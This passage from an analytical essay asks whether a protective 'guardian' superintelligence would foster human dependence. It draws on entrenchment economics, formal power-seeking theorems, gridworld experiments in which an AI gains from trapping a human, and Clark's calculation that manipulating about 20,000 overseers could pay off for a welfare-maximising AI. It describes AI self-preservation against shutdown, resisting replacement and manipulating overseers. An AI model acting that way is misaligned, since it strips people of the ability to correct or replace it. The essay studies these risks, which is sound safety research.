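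Their main example is a railway boss with spare cash. Suppose he can pay shareholders $100 million in dividends or spend it on new track. The track would be worth $90 million with him in charge and $60 million under the best available replacement. Building it would leave shareholders $10 million worse off. Once it is built, though, replacing him would cost them another $30 million, and he can use that to demand better pay or more freedom. If he owns 1 per cent of the shares, his part of the $10 million loss is only $100,000.

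The strategy works because shareholders can't sell the track for what it cost. If they could, they would sell it and fire him. He must also be better at running railways than his potential replacement, since otherwise more track would make him easier to replace. In the general model, the manager always invests somewhat more than is best for shareholders, because a little spending beyond that level costs them almost nothing but still widens his advantage over his rivals.

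A guardian would easily meet both conditions. A power grid that only its software can run is hard to undo. A superintelligence would also be better than any human replacement at nearly everything, so almost any extension of its duties would widen the gap between them, even if people got no worse at anything.

The evidence from companies is suggestive. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which firms often lost market value when they announced a bid for another company, especially firms with poor prospects, whose managers had the most reason to fear for their jobs. But managers might also make bad purchases because they enjoy running bigger companies, and Shleifer and Vishny admit that this explanation is extremely difficult to rule out. A guardian's motives would be similarly hard to judge, because new duties that made it harder to replace might also simply be good protection.

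Indirect evidence suggests that entrenchment matters most in a middle range. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) compared 371 large American companies in 1980. As the board of directors' ownership share increased, a company's market value relative to its assets first rose, then fell, then rose slightly. Their convergence-of-interest hypothesis predicts that value rises with ownership because directors have more reason to care about it, while their entrenchment hypothesis predicts the opposite. Since ownership changes directors' interests as well as their power, the fall in the middle is weak evidence about the effect of power alone.

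One of the remedies that Shleifer and Vishny discuss is better suited to the point when the incentive peaks. A board can prevent many entrenching investments by giving the chief executive some protection from competition for the job, or generous severance pay. A manager who feels safe has less need to become irreplaceable. Clark emphasises the opposite remedy, noting that employees and firms are partly disciplined by knowing that the people they serve could replace them. Both could work on a guardian, the first by removing its reason to seek dependence and the second by making dependence harder to achieve.

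### Rulers who block development

The closest thing to a formal version of the peak comes from political economy. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers sometimes block new technologies and institutions that would enrich their countries, and therefore their own treasuries, because development can make a ruler easier to overthrow, for example by enriching a rival class or gathering workers in cities. They call this the "political replacement effect."

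In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow an innovation that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. μ measures how hard he is to replace if he innovates, and γ measures how much more secure he is if he doesn't. His chance of staying in power is ½ + μ if he innovates and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks the innovation, with both kept between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens resent a ruler who denies them the extra output. He innovates if α times his chance of staying in power after innovating is at least as large as his chance of staying in power after blocking.

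Suppose the innovation would raise output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if he innovates | Value of innovating | Chance of staying if he blocks | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | 1.00 |

A ruler with no advantage innovates because citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't, while a completely secure ruler innovates because he'll still be there to tax the proceeds. A ruler whose position is between these extremes blocks innovation, giving up a tenth of his country's potential output to avoid a 30 per cent chance of losing power.

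Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the nineteenth century. The landed aristocracies of Britain and, later, Germany were secure enough to let industry grow. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled the state but feared losing it, and they resisted even railways. On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, industrial output per person in 1913 was 115 in Britain, 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative and say the ideas need proper statistical testing, which a comparison of four countries that differed in many other ways can't provide.

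They also note that rulers may neglect or block education for the same reason that they block industry, because educated people can organise against them. They find that blocking is more likely when a ruler would lose more by losing power, and less likely when there is a foreign threat, since a backward country is easier to invade. Russia's rulers, for example, dropped their opposition to industry after losing the Crimean War. A guardian that faced a hostile AI might likewise want capable human allies, even if they could also switch it off.

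The parallel between ruler and guardian is close only when both are secure, because neither an unshakeable ruler nor an unstoppable guardian needs anyone to be weak. A ruler with no advantage over his rivals allows development because they would replace him if he refused, whereas the weak guardian in the table leaves people capable because it cannot do otherwise. The guardian would share the ruler's reason only if people could choose among several possible guardians and preferred one that kept them skilled.

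### What a guardian would lose by being replaced

Managers and rulers want something for themselves. Shleifer and Vishny leave open whether their managers are after wealth, fame or perks, but their model depends on the manager losing his pay if someone else gets the job. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who loses power gets nothing afterward, however well his successor governs. A guardian might care only about protecting people. If so, it would lose nothing by being replaced with a system that protected them equally well.

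A guardian that cares about protecting people loses less from being shut down if they can look after themselves, whereas a king who loses his throne loses as much however well prepared his country is. The calculations above kept *L* at 60 whether or not people were dependent. Suppose instead that the mission would lose 60 points from a shutdown if people were dependent, but only 20 if they were self-sufficient. The override discount is then 10 per cent of 20, or 2 points, for self-sufficient people, and 3.3 per cent of 60, also 2 points, for dependent people. In this example, dependence makes shutdown a third as likely but three times as harmful, so the guardian gains nothing from it.

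This objection is weaker if the guardian thinks that nobody else could do its job. Proponents of a Guardian AI believe that humans couldn't, and a guardian that agreed would expect the next engineered plague to kill nearly as many people whether or not humans had been trained. Training them would then hardly reduce *L*, and the guardian would have a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Compensation would not weaken that reason, but good evidence that a successor could carry on the work might.

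## What do the formal results on power-seeking imply for human capacity?

Clark assumes a known goal, protecting humanity, and works out what an agent with that goal would gain. Most formal research on power-seeking instead concerns what an intelligent agent with an unknown goal would probably do.

This research builds on the idea of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's 2008 argument about self-protection and resources is an early version, and Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition in 2012. He defined an instrumental goal as convergent if achieving it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, more electricity could help both an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of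 pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips.

Most things on this list are forms of power or ways of getting it. Even if a guardian would want power whatever its exact goal, the best-known theorems don't show that it would want people to have less of it, because their models don't include people.

### POWER and what the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and its goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The agent always finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for its goal.

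A state gives the agent power, in their sense, if the agent could do well from there whatever its goal turned out to be. They measure this with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the state the agent is in.
- *γ* (gamma) is how much the agent values a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. If *γ* is 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for 1 per cent of its value. If *γ* is 0.99, it counts for 98 per cent.
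- *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted.
- *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it.

The fraction at the front turns a running total into something like a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With four states to choose from, POWER is 4/5, and with nine it is 9/10.

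The theorems compare positions by the options they leave open. They need a kind of symmetry in which a larger position contains a copy of a smaller one, meaning that if some states swapped names, the agent could do everything from the larger position that it could do from the smaller one. Turner and colleagues prove that the larger position then has at least as much POWER for most goals. They also prove that if two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is the better choice for most goals.

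Roughly, a claim holds for "most" goals if, for any goal, it is true of at least half the versions made by shuffling that goal's rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and it values them at 3, 2, 1 and 0. These values can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does better by staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that the share is also at least three-quarters in a small example world, provided the agent cares about its average reward over the long run.

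The agents in these proofs choose perfectly, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

### Where people would fit in

The theorems cover only the agent's own options. Human engineers could appear only as part of the agent's surroundings, where they could reduce its options by switching it off, or increase them by repairing its sensors or building equipment it couldn't build alone.

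Suppose a guardian has four courses of action, which give it a POWER of 0.8, and that being shut down would reduce its POWER to 0.5. As in the earlier example, the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent if people are self-sufficient and 3.3 per cent if they are dependent. The guardian's expected POWER is then 0.77 among self-sufficient people and 0.79 among dependent ones, so it gains slightly from dependence. But if the self-sufficient people included skilled engineers who opened up five more courses of action, its expected POWER among them would be 0.86. The same formula can therefore give either result, depending only on how useful the engineers are.

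Turner and colleagues conjecture that very far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that they give no extended argument for this. The conjecture would follow from the theorems only if an agent that gained options usually left other agents with fewer.

An agent can often gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each therefore has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

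A guardian and the people it protects might both want to avoid a plague and still be unwilling to defer to each other. If the guardian thinks a laboratory is dangerous and the government thinks it is harmless, they can't both make the final decision on whether it stays open.

### Two agents on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments that put a second agent into this kind of world. They are the closest thing to a direct test of how an AI's options affect a human's. The experiments come from Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, and appeared in a series of three forum posts, apparently without peer review.

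One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Both move around a grid, and each agent's reward at any moment depends on where both of them are. The design assumes that the AI learns so much faster than the human that, from the AI's side, the human seems to stand still. It has four steps:

1. The human learns the best policy for each of many goals, while the AI moves at random.
2. The experimenters freeze the human's policies.
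3. The AI learns its own best policy against each frozen human policy.
4. The experimenters calculate how well each agent does from every state, averaged over many pairs of goals.

This gives each agent a POWER of its own:

Human's POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*ₕ(*s*) − *R*ₕ(*s*)]

AI's POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*ₐ(*s*) − *R*ₐ(*s*)]

Here *R*ₕ and *R*ₐ are the rewards of the human and the AI. *V*ₐ is what the AI collects with the best possible response to the human. *V*ₕ is what the human collects by following its old policy in a world where the AI has changed its behaviour, so it is generally less than the human could get by learning again. (The human's formula as posted subtracts *R*ₐ, which looks like a slip. It makes no difference to the average in these experiments, because both agents' rewards are random numbers from the same range.)

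The first two-agent experiment used a three-by-three grid. The agents could share a cell, so there were 81 (9 × 9) joint states. The centre cell offered the most moves and the corners the fewest.

When the two agents had identical goals, their POWER was necessarily equal in all 81 states, because they always received the same reward at the same time. It was greatest when both agents were in the centre, so the human and the AI each gained from the other's freedom as well as their own.

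The AI's freedom was worth slightly more to both agents than the human's, which makes that result less encouraging for human capacity than it looks. Both agents had a POWER of 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.9139 with the positions reversed. This is probably because the AI could use its freedom better. A guardian with exactly our goals might therefore keep its own options open rather than ours if it had to choose.

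When the agents' goals were independent, meaning that knowing one revealed nothing about the other, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. States that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though they could not touch each other and had no reason to harm each other. The human did best when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner.

Part of this conflict may come from the design. Rewards depended on both agents' positions, so every move by the AI changed the rewards available to the human. The human had also learned to expect random moves from the AI, but then faced one that moved toward states of its own choosing.

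To model partly aligned goals, the experimenters made the two agents' goals identical with some probability and independent otherwise. That probability is also the correlation between the goals. As it rose from 0 to 1, the correlation between the agents' POWER rose from −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a goal correlation of about 0.2. The 0.2 threshold depends heavily on this way of mixing goals, so it is weak evidence of how much alignment a real guardian would need.

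An AI's goals can also correlate strongly with a human's while differing in important ways. The AI's favourite states could be among the human's worst even if their goals agreed nearly everywhere else. For example, a protective AI might agree with people that plague, war and famine are terrible, but prefer, among the safe futures, one in which nobody can run a power station.

### When the AI gained from trapping the human

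The later experiments all used a maze with 31 cells and gave the agents independent goals. At first the agents could share a cell, which makes 961 joint states. The experimenters then forbade sharing, which left 930 joint states and meant that an agent standing in a corridor blocked it. They tested both short-sighted agents (*γ* = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (*γ* = 0.99). The correlations between the human's POWER and the AI's were as follows.

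| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were less in conflict when they could block each other. Both had less POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way, so both did better by keeping apart. In one pair of states without blocking, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI farther off at a junction. With blocking, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human had slightly more POWER when the AI was farther away.

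For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside that corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to shut the human in. The human's POWER was much lower there than elsewhere.

When the agents couldn't block each other, the AI's POWER hardly varied with the human's position, either on the small grid or in the maze. Harris and simonsdsuo suggest that the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy wherever the human was. The AI clearly benefited from the human's confinement only when it could physically confine the human and also planned far ahead. They noticed that the effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a *γ* of 0.9, though they call this anecdotal and don't show the data.

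A guardian meant to protect humanity for centuries would have to plan far ahead, and it would have many ways to limit what people can do. The maze experiment therefore gives some reason to worry about qualities that a guardian needs. But the AI in the experiment had a goal unrelated to the human's, and nobody ran the maze with partly shared goals.

It is also unclear why trapping the human benefited the AI. The human couldn't switch the AI off, so trapping the human didn't protect it from shutdown. The most likely explanation is that the AI's rewards depended on both its own position and the human's, so a human stuck in a corridor made it easier for the AI to reach a rewarding combination and stay there. If so, this resembles the way dependence might make a guardian's work easier by making people more predictable.

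The experiments can't test the argument about override capacity because the human had no off switch. The human also couldn't learn, bargain or notice that the AI had changed. Its options were cells on a grid, a poor stand-in for skills that take years to acquire and can fade. The AI knew the human's policy perfectly, so the experiments can't represent two agents that share a goal but doubt each other's judgement. Such doubt is the most likely reason for people to switch off a well-meaning guardian.

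The series covers only a few of the hundreds of experiments Gladstone ran. It shows that agents with unrelated goals can end up in conflict over options in a very simple world, but not how often this happens in other worlds.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks whether instrumental convergence is true. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy Sia, and knowing how much it likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much it likes others.

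Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the options are to keep human engineers trained or to let their skills lapse, Sia has a 50 per cent chance of preferring each. This holds however useful the engineers are, because Sia is as likely to dislike what they would help it do as to like it.

When Sia has three or more options, he finds a bias toward those that leave less to chance. He scores each option by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, an even split between two results 0.71, and an even split among four 0.5. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, an option with a higher score is more likely to be the one Sia prefers. This is because the value of a gamble averages over results that Sia likes and dislikes, which makes a gamble much less likely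 than a certain result to be the best or worst option.

It is hard to say what this means for human skills. Helpless people might be easier to predict, but a world that relies on a single machine could turn out very differently depending on whether the machine keeps working. Gallow notes that even Sia's survival may leave more to chance than its death would, if Sia is an unusual and disruptive agent.

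Gallow finds two more biases. One is toward keeping the same desires. The other, which appears in decisions with several stages, is toward choices that leave more choices for later, and it is close to Turner's result. Gallow stresses that this second bias differs from a bias toward survival, resources or power, though they may overlap in some decisions. He finds no general bias toward those three.

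None of these probabilities applies directly to a guardian with a known goal, since nobody would choose a guardian's goal at random. A guardian that wants to prevent pandemics isn't equally likely to welcome or dislike help from virologists. But Gallow also points out that any agent may not pursue something useful because of the time it would take and the chance of failure, which Clark's formula already allows for. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one.

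### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence in reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Like Gallow, he assumes that the agent's goals are randomly generated, but he assumes less about how they are generated.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more. The agent is then more likely to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, it offers some improvement whatever the agent wants, so the agent is practically certain to choose that position. If the larger set contains the smaller one only after we swap the names of some outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger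 set, and strictly more likely if that set extends beyond the renamed smaller one in every direction.

Real choices rarely fit these patterns, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such an agent would choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. Suppose there are four outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. The second lets it choose one outcome and raise its chance to one in two, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. The table shows the best average result that two kinds of agent can get from each option, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0.

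| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes and hates one | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent that likes one outcome and hates three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Neither option gives more power in general, because an agent that is easy to please wants to be able to prevent the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to secure the best outcomes.

This gap in the theory matters less once the guardian's goal is known. Countless futures would satisfy a guardian that only had to prevent catastrophe, so it would care most about ruling out the few that didn't. It would then need to know whether capable people make those few futures more likely (for instance, by switching it off at a bad moment) or less likely (for instance, by keeping hospitals open when it breaks down), which no general theory of power can determine.

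Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking power were very large. A guardian with worldwide authority might have that chance. But an agent with such power could also keep people skilled if it wanted to, so we can't tell from its power alone what it would do with people.

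### Shuffled goals and a known one

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on power-seeking often conflate: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue so much that humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically. He argues that the theorems don't come close to establishing the third claim. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

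The third claim is much stronger than the argument for dependence requires. Letting the last course for grid engineers lapse would be far less dramatic than robbing a bank, and the guardian's other values might not forbid it. The bank example is still a reason to consider what else the guardian values before concluding that it would take a gain.

Thorstad also tests the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland contains a copy of every other region, so by Turner's reasoning most goals favour going there, and a dangerous AI could be made safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to its behaviour. A guardian, for example, would stay out however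 many states Dreamland contained, because it couldn't stop a plague from there.

His most important objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and the goals it would have if someone had shuffled its values don't influence it. Suppose a guardian gives a value of 1 to a future in which people are safe and it is still running, 1 to a future in which people are safe and it has retired, and 0 to a catastrophe. Two of the three ways to arrange these values give the catastrophe a 1. A count of shuffled goals therefore gives most of its weight to "guardians" that rate a catastrophe as highly as a safe future. These are irrelevant to what the real guardian would do, unless training could easily produce one of them.

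This objection removes most of the support that Turner's theorems might seem to give the argument for dependence. It doesn't refute the argument, because Clark derives the incentive directly from what the guardian is trying to achieve, without counting goals. It also doesn't show that a guardian would value human skill. Thorstad observes that seeking POWER is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, since an agent with that goal would also want to be well placed to achieve it.

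The objection would be weaker if developers couldn't tell which goal their training had produced, because the less they know about a guardian's goal, the more the results about agents with random goals matter. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are unlikely to end up with wildly mistaken goals. Tarsney says it is unclear how hard alignment will be, and that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should be more than enough to worry people.

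The premise that a guardian must keep its mission is also disputed. Gallow finds that random agents are biased toward preserving their desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a guardian could rationally let people rewrite its mission, and it would have less reason to keep them unable to do so. It would still have the same reason to avoid being switched off.

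## Would a guardian that cares about people want them to be capable?

Dependence may protect a guardian from shutdown, but that benefit could matter little to a guardian that sees human helplessness as a loss. People want to be safe, but they also want to run their own lives, get good at things and have a say in their future. A properly aligned guardian tries to protect what people value, so it would see a safe but helpless population as a partial failure, even if it expected never to break down or make a mistake.

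In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two ways help can weaken the people who receive it. They may trust it so completely that they stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. Or the help may be so thorough that their choices no longer affect what happens to them.

To illustrate the loss of influence, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to how rich you became, even though you seem to have earned almost all of the money, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. If the AI had instead given you $1,000,000 at the start and left you alone, you would have ended up with $1,999,750, and each dollar you earned would have made you a dollar richer. Yudkowsky concludes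 that the more generous AI would have interfered less with your life.

Yudkowsky thinks people have a real preference "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", and that a friendly AI would have to respect it. A guardian might keep people in practice by falsely warning them that it wouldn't rescue them, but that wouldn't be enough. He says we can want to be in control of our lives as well as to feel that we are.

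He tentatively suggests that the AI improve the rules of the world and then let people act for themselves. He compares this to courts that follow precedent so that people can plan knowing how the law will treat them. A guardian might, for example, check every order for synthetic DNA against a published list of dangerous sequences but leave the rest of medicine to doctors. One commenter on the essay worried that the rules people would want might be too complicated to work without an intelligence running them. This is a serious problem for a guardian, because it would have to deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

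Russell's discussion of enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019) supports the same view. The passengers on his imagined cruise ship are safe and well fed. If something is wrong with their lives, it is either that they would be in trouble if the crew disappeared or that being unable to run anything is a loss in itself. Only the second problem would matter to a guardian that was sure it would never fail. Clark mentions enfeeblement alongside a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that humanity could gradually become dependent and end up neither flourishing nor "in effective control", which suggests that losing control is a further harm.

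### What "properly aligned" assumes

If "properly aligned" means caring about everything people value, and people value being capable, then an aligned guardian values human capability by definition. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show whether developers would build such a guardian.

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use a narrower definition in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where an AI is aligned roughly if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Which goals it should have is a separate, ethical question. If the designers wanted only to prevent human extinction, a guardian that kept everyone alive and helpless would be fully aligned in this sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an aligned system would also pursue thoughtless goals if the people in charge had them.

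Most designers would probably say they wanted people to stay capable, but they would still have to build that wish into the guardian's goal. Clark argues that developers tend to define welfare by what they can measure, and that such measures tend to leave out people's control over their own affairs. If developers trained a guardian to reduce deaths and illness and to raise people's reported satisfaction with life, a capable population could get the same score as one that was dependent but well looked after.

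People also disagree about how much being capable matters. Some would love to learn to run a power station, and others would be glad never to think about electricity. Even a guardian that cared about everything people value would have to decide how much weight to give each group's wishes.

### Four goals and one helpless population

In a hypothetical country a hundred years after the guardian's launch, nobody is hungry, and hardly anyone is ill or afraid. But nobody can run a farm, a hospital or a power station without the guardian, or tell if it is making a mistake. The table shows how well this country would meet four possible goals, assuming the guardian expects never to fail and ignores the risk of shutdown.

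| The guardian's goal | Its verdict on the country | Would it train engineers? | Would it train people against their will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare survival | Complete success | No | No |
| Felt happiness | Complete success if people feel happy | Only if this made people happier | Only if this made people happier |
| Welfare that includes autonomy | Partial failure | Yes, if the capacity was worth the cost | Possibly |
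| Respect for autonomy as a limit | Acceptable if people freely chose it | Only if they asked and it had agreed to help | No |

A guardian that wanted only for people to survive might still want skilled people as a backup, but it would stop caring about their skills if it found a better backup. Even this goal has to be worded to require that people exist, because, as Clark notes, an empty world would satisfy a goal such as minimising human suffering.

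A guardian that cared only about happiness might teach people skills such as pottery, because people enjoy being good at things. It would have no reason to teach them to check its decisions unless they enjoyed that too. *Fun theory*, a GreaterWrong entry on what would make a future worth living in, warns that an AI that optimised only for pleasure might stimulate our brains into endless bliss and leave us with no other experiences.

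Feeling in control wouldn't protect people from this guardian. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a preprint that draws on neuroscience and psychology, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) distinguish feeling in control from being in control. They cite evidence that subtle cues can make people wrongly feel they caused something. A guardian might therefore make people feel in control while keeping control itself.

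Whether that would be bad depends on one's theory of a good life. In the comments on *Free to Optimize*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of "fun". Yudkowsky said yes. He was using "fun" to mean what is worth having, and he thought it matters whether the person you love is real or a mindless puppet. Someone who thinks only experiences matter would reject this, and would have trouble explaining what the helpless country lacked.

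If welfare includes autonomy, the guardian has a reason to make people capable, but it can trade their capability for other benefits. It might let people become very helpless if that made their lives slightly longer. It might also force people to study engineering for their own good, even though forcing them would reduce their autonomy.

Treating autonomy as a limit rules out such trades. The guardian couldn't lie to people or sabotage their schools, however much good it expected to do. But this limit wouldn't necessarily require it to stop people from losing their skills. If nobody signed up for the last course for grid engineers, a guardian that respected people's choices would let the course close. The limit therefore protects people better against manipulation than against a gradual loss of skills. Designers could also have the guardian promote human capacity, but never by force or deceit.

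### Twenty thousand overseers

A guardian that genuinely cares about people's welfare would not destroy humanity. Clark argues that paternalism is still "coherent" for such a guardian, which might reduce the chance that people would switch it off, since it could do that without hurting anyone.

His argument depends on the guardian having far fewer overseers than beneficiaries. Billions of people might benefit from it, but only the overseers can switch it off. If the guardian's goal includes people's autonomy, manipulating the overseers counts as a harm, but a tiny one compared with everyone's total welfare.

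On Clark's assumptions, a welfare goal deters manipulation only if

*N* ≤ *μρ*

- *N* is the guardian's net gain from manipulating the overseers, as a share of the most it could achieve.
- *μ* is the share of an overseer's welfare that the manipulation destroys.
- *ρ* is the overseers' share of the population.

Clark puts the number of overseers at about 20,000, in a world of 8.1 billion people, so *ρ* is about 0.0000025. Even if manipulation destroyed everything of value in those 20,000 lives, a guardian that could achieve 100 points would lose only 0.00025 points. In the earlier example, the guardian gained 1.56 points by making itself indispensable. If it could gain as much by manipulating overseers, the gain would be more than 6,000 times the loss.

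The figure of 20,000 is an assumption. It is meant to cover the staff of every leading AI laboratory and the relevant regulators, but nobody keeps a list of them. Clark notes that the number of people who could actually stop a system is probably much smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion, and that ten times as many wouldn't change it. Other assumptions matter more:

- The guardian adds up welfare person by person and counts everyone equally. If it gave extra weight to the worst off, it might refuse to sacrifice even one overseer.
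- Manipulation harms only the overseers. If living under a power that nobody can hold to account is itself a harm, then everyone suffers it, and the small number of overseers no longer makes the loss small.
- The most the guardian could achieve equals the total welfare of the population. If it could improve people's lives only slightly, the harm to overseers would weigh more heavily.
- The guardian is a settled agent, so it sees no value in being corrected.
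- Manipulation would be worth the trouble if the guardian ignored the harm to overseers. Otherwise there is nothing to deter.

Clark admits that these conditions exclude every well-developed philosophical theory on which the autonomy of the governed matters. He thinks his result is important mainly because real training objectives may be closer to the crude version than to anything a philosopher would defend.

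The result also depends on how many people the guardian serves. In Clark's example, 200 of a community's 10,000 members are overseers, so *ρ* is 2 per cent. The welfare goal could then deter manipulation worth up to 2 per cent of what the guardian could achieve. If the overseers lived elsewhere and the guardian cared only about the community, it would give no weight to harm to them.

### When everybody becomes dependent

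Clark makes an exception for campaigns that manipulate the general public. The guardian must then count the harm to everyone it manipulates, and if enough people are affected, that harm may outweigh the campaign's benefits.

Clark doesn't apply this exception to dependence, but it seems to carry over. Keeping all of humanity dependent affects everyone, so a guardian whose goal includes people's capacity has to count eight billion losses instead of 20,000. If dependence lowered each person's welfare by 5 per cent, the guardian would lose 5 points, far more than the 1.56 it would gain. With these invented numbers, dependence stops being worthwhile for the guardian once it lowers each person's welfare by about 1.6 per cent, or 2.2 per cent if the guardian counts the loss only when its attempt succeeds.

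This is probably the best reason to think that a caring guardian wouldn't want people to be helpless, but it works only if the guardian's goal gives enough weight to people's capacity. If the guardian cares only about how people feel, and they feel fine, it sees no loss for any one person, so the total across eight billion people is also zero.

Keeping people capable may also burden the people themselves. If everyone had to practise for life without the guardian for one week a year, that would take up about 2 per cent of their time. If the guardian valued their capacity at only 1 per cent of their welfare, it might cancel the practice week for their benefit, even if nobody could ever switch it off.

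Finally, a whole country can become dependent on a guardian after only a few of its citizens lose a skill. Suppose the world needs 100,000 engineers to run its power grids by hand. If the guardian counted only the loss to those engineers, letting their skills lapse would lower its score by about 0.001 points, even if their lives lost all their value. Everyone else would become dependent without losing any skill, since most people never knew how to run a grid. To reflect the full loss, the guardian's goal has to include what people can do together as well as what each of them can do alone.

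### Doing what people want

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI can reduce human agency while sincerely trying to do what people want. They define agency as having many worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them.

An AI of this kind learns to propose things that people will approve. If people don't notice that a proposal will leave them with fewer options in ten years, they won't reject it for that reason. Predicting such effects for everyone is difficult, so the AI probably won't do it unless told to. People with simple, predictable wishes are also easier to satisfy, so an AI that can influence what people want may do better by making their wishes simpler. This incentive doesn't depend on the off switch.

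They illustrate the problem with small simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four options. One yields 1 every time, and the others yield 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 one time in a hundred. All four average 1, so the person has no reason to prefer any of them. An AI watches 10,000 choices and keeps updating its estimate of which option is best. Over ten runs, it favoured the four options 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time.

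In the next simulation, the value that the person placed on each of four options drifted at random, and after 10,000 steps the person was still using all four. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged most valuable and slightly raised its value to the person. Although each nudge was a two-hundredth the size of the random influence, one option eventually crowded out the rest. An AI that knew only the person's original values had a similar but weaker effect. Strictly limiting how far the AI could shift the values preserved more variety, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

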